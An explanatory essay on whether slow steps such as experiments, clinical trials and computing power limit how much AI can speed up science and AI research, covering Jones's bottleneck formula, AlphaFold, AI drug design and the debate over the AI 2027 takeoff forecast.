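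No real machine is infinitely productive, so the next table uses Jones's formula for machines that improve by a finite amount. It assumes, as Jones does, that machines start out doing half of all tasks for a third of total spending. At θ = −1, this implies they already produce four times as much per dollar as people would. Machines are equally productive, on average, at the tasks they take over.

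| Human tasks that machines take over | Machines no better than now | 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

Jones concludes that the share of tasks machines can do matters more than how well they do them. Automating 90% of human tasks with machines that are 10 times better speeds up progress 14-fold, while automating 25% with infinitely good machines speeds it up only fourfold. Improving the machines also has diminishing returns. At first, a 1% improvement raises the rate of progress by about a third of 1%, because machines receive a third of the money. By the time they are 100 times better, they receive about 5% of it, and a further 1% improvement has little effect.

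Breadth limits how much research can speed up, but how close research comes to that limit depends on the quality of the machines. If machines took over every human task but were no better than today's, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast, the same gain as from perfect machines that took over none of those tasks. If machines were barely worth using, extending them to all tasks would bring no gain.

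At θ = −1, a tenfold acceleration requires machines to take over at least about 53% of human tasks, however good the machines are. If they take over 60%, they need to be about 116 times better than now, and if they take over 80%, about 11 times better. Jones applies this to Amodei's picture of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which millions of AI systems think 10 to 100 times as fast as people. If more than half of what researchers do cannot be done on a computer, these systems cannot speed up progress tenfold. A field such as pure mathematics, where nearly all the tasks are cognitive, could gain far more than particle physics.

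The multiples describe the first jump in the rate of progress. Jones expects later gains to be smaller for outcomes that normally grow by a steady percentage, such as income per person or the power of computer chips, because the evidence suggests each further percentage gain takes more research than the last. In the wider economy, industries that improve slowly would hold back growth, just as slow tasks hold back research.

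### How well anyone knows θ

One of Jones's two informal tests for θ is how much a single mistake matters. A student who answers 98% of an exam correctly has done very well, but a rocket with 98% of its parts in order may still blow up. An arithmetic mean therefore suits the exam but not the rocket. Since a rocket without its engine won't leave the ground, θ for building rockets must be zero or less.

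A step can pass this test for being indispensable without capping progress. At θ = 0, the geometric mean, a missing engine also reduces the result to zero, but as long as there is an engine, improving the other inputs raises the result without limit. The argument that slow steps cap the speed of science therefore holds only if θ is clearly negative.

The other test is whether progress sped up sharply when an important task became vastly easier. Statistical software can analyse a million observations in seconds, which would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Jones doubts that economics has advanced ten times as fast since, while admitting that nobody knows quite how to measure its progress. Telescopes and microscopes improved human eyesight enormously, but astronomers still struggle with dark matter and doctors with many diseases. Jones gives AlphaFold as another example.

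These cases suggest bottlenecks, but we can't use them to tell a harmonic mean from a milder one unless the task was a large part of the work. Suppose calculation once took a tenth of economists' budgets and then became a million times cheaper. The overall gain would be only fourfold with a geometric mean, and about 1.2-fold at θ = −1. Over several decades, either gain could go largely unnoticed. The millionfold figure is also too high, because before computers economists ran small regressions and didn't attempt ones that would have taken a lifetime.

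The only estimate that covers many fields comes from earlier work by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, who fitted the same kind of formula to hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found θ below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1. However, they compared projects in which the people varied, not the machines. Jones argues that the same principles apply, but how far a strong colleague can make up for a weak one may differ from how far abundant analysis can make up for scarce experiments. The median is also a poor guide to any one field. For a project that is half slow work, the ceiling is 4 at θ = −1 but 8 at −0.5 and 2.8 at −2.

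Researchers' use of AI provides a different kind of evidence, because the amount of extra work they do on the tasks AI speeds up shows how useful they find that work. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that they used to spend half their time on code, that AI speeds up nothing else, and that they divide their time to get the most research done. Time takes the place of Jones's budget.

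If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, the amount of code could at most double, because expanding the other work from half the day to the whole day would only double it. An eightfold increase in code therefore rules out fixed proportions. At θ = −1, that increase would mean that AI had made coding about 23 times faster and that researchers now spent 17% of their time on it. At θ = −2.3, coding would have to be about 114 times faster and take only 3.5% of their time. Kwa finds this implausible and infers that θ is at least −1. At exactly −1, a researcher's output would be 2.75 times what it was, above the limit of 2 that Amdahl's law sets when half the work does not speed up.

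The inference depends on the extra code being worth writing. Kwa notes that AI may need more lines for the same function, but even if it used 1.83 times as many, a very rough estimate, the true increase would be more than fourfold. A harder problem is code that nobody would have written by hand and that adds little, such as code for a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Researchers may also write more code because it has become fun, which would not show that code can replace other work. Kwa presents the conclusions as personal opinion, and some colleagues at METR disagree.

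Estimates for a whole AI laboratory can differ on whether computing power and staff can replace each other. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of the two between 2014 and 2024, as wages rose relative to the price of computing. If a laboratory buys much more computing when it becomes relatively cheap, the two inputs can probably replace each other. This method gave a θ of about 0.6, so neither input would put a ceiling on progress.

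Whitfill and Wu then measured computing power by how many experiments it could run on models close in size to the largest current ones. Each such experiment has needed more computing power as models have grown. With this measure, they estimated from the same data that staff and experiments are needed in nearly fixed proportions, a θ close to minus infinity. They had only 27 yearly observations and, for lack of better data, assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. They do not claim to know which version is right.

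Measuring θ directly would require varying the quality of the machines. Jones suggests doing this with AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their systems. PaperBench, for example, breaks down the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. Experimenters could improve or worsen the work on some of the tasks and record how many complete replications succeed. Benchmarks usually report the average percentage of correct answers, which treats one task as a full replacement for another and so assumes away the bottlenecks that θ is supposed to measure.

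## When cheap thinking changes the steps themselves

The serial part of a program stays the same until a programmer rewrites the code. Researchers revise their plans much more readily, especially when one step suddenly becomes much easier. The claim that slow steps cap the speed of science assumes that those steps will stay slow and that each step's share of the total time will remain what it is today. Revised plans can make either assumption false.

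Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments. If thinking took no time, the project would go twice as fast, which is the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law. But if better thinking also halved the number of experiments each result needs, the experiments would take a quarter of the original project time, and the maximum speedup would rise to fourfold. If AI's proposals were instead plausible but often wrong, so that each result needed twice as many experiments, the experiments alone would take as long as the whole original project, and there would be no speedup.

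If each result comes to need h times as much slow time as before, then

speedup = 1 / (hs + (1 − s)/N),

and the ceiling is 1/(hs). The table is for s = 50%.

| Slow time per result, h | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| Same as before | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Twice as much | 0.95 | 0.995 | 1 |

In the bottom row, results arrive slightly later than they did before AI. A project diary kept before AI was introduced would show experiments taking 50% of the time in every row, because h depends on what people do afterwards. AI can lower h by replacing a slow step, reducing the number of experiments or giving people a reason to reorganise the laboratory. It can raise h by creating new slow steps.

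### AlphaFold and the structures behind it

Until 2021, finding the three-dimensional shape of an unfamiliar protein usually required an experiment. In the most common method, a laboratory makes and purifies the protein, grows it into a crystal and fires X-rays at it. One structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. The Protein Structure Initiative, a US programme designed for high output, deposited structures for fewer than 3% of its chosen proteins, according to *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026). A survey of research projects in 2019 would have classed all of this as laboratory work that faster thinking could not shorten.

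AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, which biologists can read cheaply from DNA. The field's regular blind test scores predictions by roughly the percentage of amino acids placed close enough to their true positions. Winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 before 2018. AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020, about the level the assessors treat as equal to an experiment. Google DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later.

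For some users, AlphaFold's predictions did replace the slow step. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, describe how the biochemist Andrea Pauli's group knew that a protein on zebrafish eggs was essential for fertilisation but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of another protein, which nobody had solved. The group used it to propose that three sperm proteins join up to recognise the egg, then tested the idea in the laboratory. After AlphaFold's release, papers on proteins without an experimental structure rose by 16 to 25% relative to papers on proteins that already had one.

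Structural biologists, however, kept solving structures at the same rate. Hill and Stein found that more than 60% of the structures deposited in early 2024, near the end of their data, came from measurements made after AlphaFold's release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. One reason is that predictions usually show a protein in its default state, while researchers often want its shape when it is bound to a drug or another protein. Habit may be another reason, since people with a rare skill like to keep using it.

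Predictions have also made the experiments easier. X-ray data are much simpler to interpret if the researcher can start from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, researchers used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no similar solved structure. By the end of Hill and Stein's data, the gap was below ten points, because researchers could start from a predicted structure instead.

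Other studies report more experiments. Mohnen and Gans found that deposits rose by 41% for proteins that AlphaFold predicts confidently throughout. They compared proteins with good and poor predictions, so part of the rise could be effort that shifted from the poorly predicted proteins to the well-predicted ones, which would leave Hill and Stein's total flat. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 submit structures at a 45 to 49% higher rate. But those researchers chose to use it, and Hill and Stein cite evidence that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to make that choice. Google DeepMind supported the Innovation Growth Lab's study, but the lab kept control of the method and the report.

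AlphaFold also depended on slow work that others had already done. DeepMind trained it partly on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and John Jumper, who led the team, calls public data "essential" to AlphaFold in EMBL's *AlphaFold uses open data and AI to discover the 3D protein universe*. Laboratories have deposited about 130,000 different structures since the 1970s, which at $100,000 each is roughly $13 billion of experiments. AI could take over this step because thousands of laboratories had repeated it for decades and stored the results in one place. Few other steps in research have a comparable archive.

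Future AI systems will learn from the experiments scientists choose to do now. Mohnen and Gans found that the number of new structures for proteins already in the archive rose by 64%, while the number of first structures for new proteins did not rise, and structures with unfamiliar folds became less common. Later models may therefore get better at predicting how known proteins move and bind without improving much on those with unfamiliar folds.

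### Fewer and better-chosen experiments

Many drugs work by binding to a particular protein in the body. Finding a molecule that binds used to mean testing a great many candidates. In *Chai Discovery's Bitter Lesson*, an interview on the website of the investor Sequoia Capital, the founders of the drug-design company Chai say the share of their designed antibodies that bind rose from under 0.1% to 16%. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed binding proteins for 15 targets and succeeded with 14, and that 22 to 35% of the individual designs worked.

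The number of tests needed falls steeply as the success rate rises. The last column assumes that each design has the same chance of binding, independent of the others.

| Share of designs that bind | Average tests per success | Tests for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 16% | 6.3 | 18 |
| 22% | 4.5 | 13 |
| 35% | 2.9 | 7 |

Successes are not really independent, because every design can fail on a hard target, as Claude's did on one. Most of the drop came from specialised models rather than from Claude. These models already needed only tens of designs for many targets, according to Shanehsazzadeh (2026) in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*. Claude supplied the expertise and labour to run them, which used to take a specialist weeks or months per target.

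The time saved by avoiding these tests is harder to estimate. A laboratory can test dozens of designs in parallel, so going from 18 to 7 saves materials but little time, while going from 3,000 to 18 may save a whole screening campaign. The largest savings come when a better choice removes a whole round of experiments. A molecule that binds can still fail later in cells, animals or people.

Agrawal and colleagues regard this kind of guidance as AI's main promise for science. Researchers could never try every combination of questions, ideas and designs, but a model that predicts which ones will work can help them choose. People on both sides of the argument about *AI 2027* make similar points about experiments in AI research.

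### A laboratory rebuilt for speed

Capable's promise of data within 24 hours of designing a drug depends mostly on how it arranged its laboratory. Blekhman relays the company's account that its five modules besides drug design cover machine-learning infrastructure, rapid synthesis, quality control, cell testing and mouse testing. The first arguably counts as AI too, but the other four make or test molecules. Capable is also hiring engineers to connect its robotic arms and liquid-handling machines.

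The veterinarians on standby show that some of the time had been spent waiting for a vet. In the simplest model of a queue, where jobs arrive at random, the average wait is nine times the length of the average job if the vet is busy 90% of the time. If the vet is busy half the time, the average wait is one job-length. The total time, including the job itself, falls from ten job-lengths to two, although the vet works no faster. Few laboratories want to pay skilled people to be idle half the day, so such queues are common, and project diaries record the waiting as laboratory time.

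The hours saved came from the laboratory, but faster design makes them more valuable. Suppose designing a molecule takes four weeks and testing it takes another four. Cutting the test to one day shortens the cycle from 56 days to 29, a speedup of 1.9. If AI has already made design almost instant, the same cut shortens the cycle from 28 days to one, a speedup of 28. A company that would never have paid for standby vets before AI might do so afterwards. Slow steps are therefore most likely to be sped up once everything around them is fast.

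The 24-hour figure is the company's own claim, and a speedup can't be calculated from it without a figure for the same work in an ordinary laboratory. A day with a mouse is presumably long enough to see how much of a drug reaches the blood or whether it does immediate harm, but not to see whether it slows a disease that develops over months.

Public institutions can reorganise too, but they usually need more pressure than companies do. Saquinavir, the first drug to block HIV's protease enzyme, won approval in 1995 after about six years of development instead of the usual 10 to 15. Hill and Stein attribute this to the faster review procedures that regulators created during the AIDS epidemic. Without an emergency, change may take much longer. Blekhman compares AI with office computers, which had little visible effect on productivity in the 1980s. The gains came more than a decade after firms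 began investing, once they had retrained staff and redesigned their work.

### New checks and longer queues

AI also gives people more to check. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted structures with experimental ones, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were in the wrong position. Scientists at Berkeley Lab recommend treating the predictions as hypotheses to confirm by experiment. They find the predictions very useful for broad comparisons between proteins, but think that fitting a drug into a binding site requires experimental data. A drug designer who starts from a prediction may therefore still have to solve the structure experimentally to check it.

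More candidates also mean more work to characterise them. The founders of 10x Science, a start-up that sells AI for this work, say in Y Combinator's *10x Science* that the bottleneck in protein drugs is now characterising candidates well enough to pick the best, rather than designing them. They have a commercial interest in this claim, but the same thing happened in software, where code reviews took longer after firms adopted coding agents.

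Some of these delays come from other people's use of AI. Blekhman writes that journals now need months just to find willing reviewers. Suppose the reviewers in a field can handle 100 papers a month, and AI raises submissions from 95 to 110. The backlog then grows by ten papers a month, and after two years a new paper waits 2.4 months longer than before, even if its authors have never used AI. They could not have predicted this delay using only their own records from before the change.

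### Amodei's limiting factors

The best-known argument that slow steps will become less of a limit comes from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which forecast 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10. Amodei rejects both the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. Amodei thinks the useful question is how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. The essay lists five things that might limit the benefits of intelligence, just as a lack of planes limits what an air force gains from more pilots.

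| Limiting factor | Example | Possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals |
| Need for data | Physicists lack the data to choose between theories | Build a larger particle accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | The body's chemistry is hard to untangle | Better tools for measuring or changing one part at a time |
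| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Improve the trial system, or run trials where there is less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

Amodei expects these factors to limit AI heavily at first. He argues that intelligence then "increasingly routes around" them, although they never disappear completely. In the terms above, h starts near 1 and falls.

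Amodei draws his evidence from the history of biology. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a technique such as gene editing with CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than long experiments. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many teams could pursue them at once. Amodei therefore guesses that AI could make them at least ten times as often.

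As Amodei says, these are judgements from experience. They may suffer from hindsight, because a discovery looks overdue once somebody has made it, and nobody can list the promising ideas that would have failed in the laboratory. The argument still directly challenges estimates based on time shares. If one new technique removes years of work from thousands of later projects, its inventors' thinking takes up a tiny share of total research time but greatly reduces that total.

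Amodei's limit on speed differs from Amdahl's. He is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. If the first takes ten years, both are hundredfold accelerations, so an Amdahl ceiling on the rate of progress would allow both or rule out both. Amodei treats them differently because he thinks each project takes a minimum time, since experiments have a minimum duration and scientists must repeat them a minimum number of times, but almost any number of projects can run in parallel.

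Developing a way to avoid a slow step can itself be slow. A larger accelerator takes years to build, and a laboratory test that replaces animal testing needs its own trials before anyone trusts it. An alternative that takes 12 years to develop cannot speed up research in the period covered by a 10-year forecast, however much time it saves later.

### What clinical trials are for

Amodei's argument has met the most specific opposition over clinical trials. In the essay, Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, since detecting a small benefit takes a very large study. Effective treatments go faster. For example, regulators authorised the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. In a later interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs.

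Teslo, a geneticist who works on trial reform, replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Asimov Press, 2026), which distinguishes a trial's chance of success from its speed. Only about 10% of the drugs that enter trials succeed. If all of them did, the same number of candidates would yield about ten times as many medicines, but each would still have to wait for its trials to finish.

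Teslo argues that a trial is more than a formality, even when everybody expects the drug to work, because trials have two functions. Large, late trials mainly establish whether a treatment works and is safe. Researchers use small, early ones mainly to learn how the drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds. Most AI systems for drug development are trained on data from cells and animals, which are imperfect guides to people. To design drugs that almost never fail, these systems would need much more data from humans. That data comes from trials, so skipping them would keep the systems from becoming that reliable.

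Osteoporosis shows how a good drug candidate can still face a slow trial. Researchers have an unusually reliable animal model for the disease, a rat with its ovaries removed. Large late-stage trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. Yet these trials typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because fractures are rare and researchers must wait for enough of them to occur. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

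This is strong evidence against the claim that a high chance of success makes trials quick, but weaker evidence against the essay's claim about powerful drugs, because a drug can be almost certain to work and still be only a little better than the existing treatment. Suppose a new drug lowers the fracture rate by 20%. By the standard formula, a trial needs to record about 630 fractures for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the drug halves the rate, about 65 fractures are enough, and a trial that would have taken four years takes about six months with the same number of patients. This calculation assumes the drug works at once and ignores side effects, which may take years to appear no matter how well it protects bones.

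Doctors can also shorten the wait by measuring a surrogate endpoint, something that changes sooner. For osteoporosis, the obvious candidate is bone density. Teslo reports that the effort to get regulators to accept it took 12 years, mostly because companies held the data separately, no company had much reason to pay for a measure that all its competitors could use, and the approval procedure was long and unclear. AI could help with the analysis, but the analysis accounted for little of the delay.

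Teslo and Amodei both think trials are needlessly slow, and both want better surrogates and less bureaucracy. They disagree about how much of this will follow from better AI. Teslo thinks it requires legal reform, such as Australia's system, in which most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator has been notified. Industry leaders told Teslo that this gets drugs to the first patients about twice as fast as in the United States. Fiona Marshall, who heads biomedical research at Novartis, similarly says in Fortune (2026) that AI might eventually take five years off drug discovery but cannot bypass human safety trials. For a drug that now takes 10 to 15 years, saving five would be a speedup of 1.5 to 2.

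Slow trials also affect which research people attempt. Teslo cites a 2015 study comparing blood cancers with solid tumours. US regulators accept surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. If AI produces good candidates for every disease, money may move towards diseases with quick trials and away from ageing and osteoporosis. The average trial would then get shorter even if no particular trial had become faster, and someone surveying the field could easily mistake this shift in funding for a speedup in the trials themselves.

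### What an old share can predict

If a project keeps its old plan, the share of time each step took before AI gives a sound limit on the overall speedup. These shares are useful in the first months after a new tool arrives, or when a tool speeds up only one step. They also show where changing the plan would help most, since longer steps leave more time to save.

It can't give the ceiling after the plan changes, and its estimate can be too high or too low. Each change in the table is added to those above it.

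| Change to the half-slow project | Slow time left (old project = 100%) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2 |
| AI replaces a fifth of the slow work | 40% | 2.5 |
| The rest needs half as many experiments | 20% | 5 |
| Each experiment takes three-quarters as long | 15% | 6.7 |
| New checks take 10% of the old project time | 25% | 4 |

The same checks would have lowered the ceiling only from 2 to 1.7 if they had been added to the original plan. The more researchers shorten the old slow steps, the more a new one lowers the ceiling.

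The reason a step is slow is a better guide to whether it will stay slow than its share of the total time. In 2019, solving a protein's structure and counting fractures in a trial could each have taken three years. Models could learn to predict structures from a public archive of solved examples, and for many purposes a prediction now replaces the experiment. The fracture trial still has to wait for people to break bones, unless the drug is much better or regulators accept another measure.

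When biology does set the length of a wait, it is safer to base a forecast on that length in months than on the wait's share of the project's total time, because the share grows as the other steps speed up.

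## The dispute over AI research itself

Nearly all AI research happens on computers, without waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover, so faster thinking should speed it up more than it speeds up medicine. People have also argued about Amdahl's law most directly in this field. The argument started with *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, an AI company hands its research over to its own systems, and by December 2027 they have become far better than the best people at every mental task.

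### The speedups in AI 2027

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* divides the path into milestones. It estimates how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help or more computing power, and how many times faster research would go once the company had AI of that standard. The table gives these estimates. Its last two columns apply Amdahl's law, under which a speedup of 25 is possible only if at most 1/25 of the original work stays at human speed.

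| Milestone | Speedup | Human time to the next milestone | Most work that can stay at human speed | In a working year of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 3.4 years | 20% | 400 hours |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 4% | 80 hours |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.4% | 8 hours |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | 0.05% | 1 hour |

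In the scenario, the company has a superhuman AI researcher in August 2027, a superintelligent one in November and superintelligence in December. It therefore does 19 years of human work in about three months and another 95 years' worth in about one month, or roughly 76 and then 1,140 times the human pace on average. The forecasters did not claim that this pace was likely, and one of them, Eli Lifland, put the chance of events moving at least that fast at 20%.

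### Newman's objection

Steve Newman replied within weeks in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Newman argued that speedups of this size require nearly every detail of the work to speed up. Engineers often run into Amdahl's law when they try to make a system just twice as fast, so Newman called a forecast of a 2,000-fold speedup "pricing to perfection". Besides designing and running experiments, people building a model must collect and clean data, write tests, manage training runs and check for safety, and the list grows as models become more complicated. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others.

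A reader suggested that Amdahl's law might instead support a large speedup. Perhaps research takes people so long because they are especially bad at some step, and an AI that was good at it would remove the bottleneck. Newman replied with an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them, including any that people are especially bad at, and moderately better at 40, but it is no real help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster.

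The AI 2027 forecasters had expected this objection. They described a hypothetical AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out, which takes half of researchers' time. Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to a factor of 2. But the forecasters argued that progress could more than double if the AI chose much better experiments, because each experiment would achieve more. In effect, they denied that every result needs the same amount of each step. If each advance needed only a tenth as many experiments, the limit would rise to 20. The argument is sound, but a limit of 2,000 would require each advance to need only a thousandth as many experiments.

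Newman accepted that choosing experiments well can make up for some slow work, but doubted that it can make up for all of it, since research involves much more than choosing and running experiments. Newman also expected AI to learn to run experiments long before it learned to choose them, so better choices would come too late to explain the early speedups. AI has indeed taken over much of the coding first.

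In a separate essay, *When Decades Become Days*, Newman worked out what a 2,500-fold speedup might require. AI would have to choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times more from each, avoid bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use 25 times less computing power per experiment. Newman thought any one of these would be a remarkable achievement. Because the four gains multiply, missing one would still leave a large speedup. Without the reduction in computing power, for example, it would be 100-fold.

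### What "superhuman" covers

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied in the comments on Newman's essay that the definitions of the milestones rule out such a cap. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job of the best human researcher faster, and is cheap enough to run in many copies. If ten activities still limited research to human speed, the company would not have reached the milestone.

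Greenblatt's second reply was that AI could still speed up Newman's ten activities by working faster than people. Suppose AI is only as good as people at these activities, and extra copies do not help. In the forecast, these systems work 30 times faster than people, so the ten activities would take a thirtieth of the time, and the cap on the overall speedup would rise from 100 to 3,000. Research would reach that cap only if everything else took no time. If the other 99% of the work went 900 times faster, with 30 times as many researchers each working 30 times as fast and no losses from sharing the work, research as a whole would go about 700 times faster.

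Newman answered that speed is little use for work that AI does badly. If AI systems chose experiments poorly, even many fast systems might be worth very little, and people would still have to choose the experiments. Greenblatt replied that this may be true of weaker systems, but not of one that has already matched the best researchers.

Greenblatt then asked Newman to consider pure mathematics, assuming for simplicity that it needs no computing power. A billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster, would presumably make progress more than 1,000 times as fast. Mathematics also involves many different activities, so variety alone cannot explain what holds AI research back. The important difference is that AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and thinking faster does not give them more computers.

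Greenblatt took this limit seriously but thought better judgement could raise it a great deal. Greenblatt guessed that the typical employee of an AI company gets perhaps a tenth as much out of the same computing power as the best one. An AI two such tenfold gaps ahead of the best employee would get 100 times as much as that employee. This extrapolates from a guess to an ability well beyond that of any researcher who has ever lived. Greenblatt still thought the speedups in AI 2027 were too high, but also thought people would need somewhat less time between milestones than the forecasters had assumed.

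In a follow-up post, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once each milestone was reached. Newman had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, and had not realised that the system was supposed to handle nearly everything that goes into a better model. The forecasters' definition was slightly narrower. Lifland said it covered whatever a company's researchers and engineers currently do to make AI better at AI research, but probably not collecting data, and that the system might be somewhat worse than people at a few activities.

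The argument over the cap of 100 was therefore mostly about definitions. Both sides accepted that if 1% of the work stays at human speed, the whole can go at most 100 times faster. They disagreed about whether a system that leaves 1% at human speed should count as a superhuman researcher. Defining the term broadly, so that the system must be close to superhuman at everything, makes the speedups easier to believe. It also makes the dates harder to believe, because a company would have to build such a system without already having one to help, so Newman considered allowing more time for the early milestones.

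Newman remained unsure how quickly AI would improve at messy tasks, whose results are hard to check, and whether such speedups are possible while the supply of computing power, real-world data and human experts stays roughly fixed. The second doubt is about the law itself, because even a perfect researcher would need those inputs. Newman still found the largest speedups hard to accept, but acknowledged that this might be a failure of intuition.

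### A company slowed down fifty times

Greenblatt tried to correct that intuition by imagining the opposite of a speedup. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) compares three companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of work by one Nvidia H100 chip, but very different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
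| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Typical of a leading AI company | A leading AI company after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of the time. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp only slightly faster, has to explain why the two steps would have such different effects.

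SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many. Greenblatt made the increase larger than the cut because each extra person adds less as a company grows, much like Trammell's limit on research done in parallel. After Greenblatt's adjustments for this, a fivefold cut in staff reduces useful labour by a factor of 3.1 (5^0.7), and a fiftyfold increase raises it by a factor of 3.2 (50^0.3).

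The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because losing an input can do far more harm than adding more of it does good. In Greenblatt's own example, a wheat farm with a hundredth of the water would grow much less wheat, but a hundred times as much water would hardly help. Whether AI research is like the farm depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. Suppose the two are equally important, the number of experiments stays fixed, and the amount of labour changes 100-fold.

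| How labour and experiments combine | A hundredth of the labour | A hundred times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean (θ = 0) | 10 times slower | 10 times faster |
| θ = −0.5 | 30 times slower | 3.3 times faster |
| Harmonic mean (θ = −1) | 50.5 times slower | 1.98 times faster |
| Smaller of the two | 100 times slower | No faster |

The two steps match only in the top row. Someone who accepts the harmonic mean can agree that SlowCorp would be severely slowed and still expect AutomatedCorp to be only twice as fast as NormalCorp.

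Greenblatt doubts that AI research is like the farm. Computing power for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition program of 2012, and researchers kept finding good uses for it. Greenblatt thinks it would be a coincidence if labour stopped mattering at exactly today's level of computing power. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than people could make the same comparison, with human-speed researchers in the place of AutomatedCorp. One commenter replied that the relevant input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, which has not grown in the same way because the models have grown too. When Whitfill and Wu switched to this measure, their estimate changed from easy substitution between labour and computing power to almost none.

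Another commenter objected that SlowCorp would fail partly because nobody had prepared for having 625,000 chips per researcher and too little time for an ordinary training run. In a world that had always worked this way, companies would have learned to train models in a day and to automate the tuning that people now do by hand. SlowCorp would still be slower than a normal company, but nobody can easily say by how much from this comparison.

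### Five researchers on computing power

People who run such experiments also disagree about how much the supply of computing power would slow them down. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 digital copies, each as skilled as the original and 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much labour. In this scenario, computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, with enough extra to run the copies.

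The last two columns of the table are about how much faster the experiments themselves would go, not the whole of research.

| Researcher | Overall forecast | Overall speedup | Gain from better-designed experiments | Gain from smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years' progress in 4 or 5 | 2–2.5 | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years' progress in 18 months | 3.3 | Less than from fixing all bugs | More than from fixing all bugs |
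| 3 | 60 years' progress in 3 | 20 | 2–4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 years' progress in 3 or 4 | 2.5–3.3 | 2–5 times | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 10 years' progress in 1 or 2 | 5–10 | 10–15% | 15–20% |

(Researcher 2 thought that fixing all bugs would make experiments 1.5 to 2 times as fast.)

Most of the five said the main limit was the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for computers to become available. Under Amdahl's law, speedups of 2 to 20 would mean that between 50% and 5% of research time cannot be shortened by extra labour. The imaginary workforce is much like AI 2027's superhuman researchers, which also work 30 times as fast as people, but none of the five expected the speedup of 25 that the scenario assigned to those superhuman researchers.

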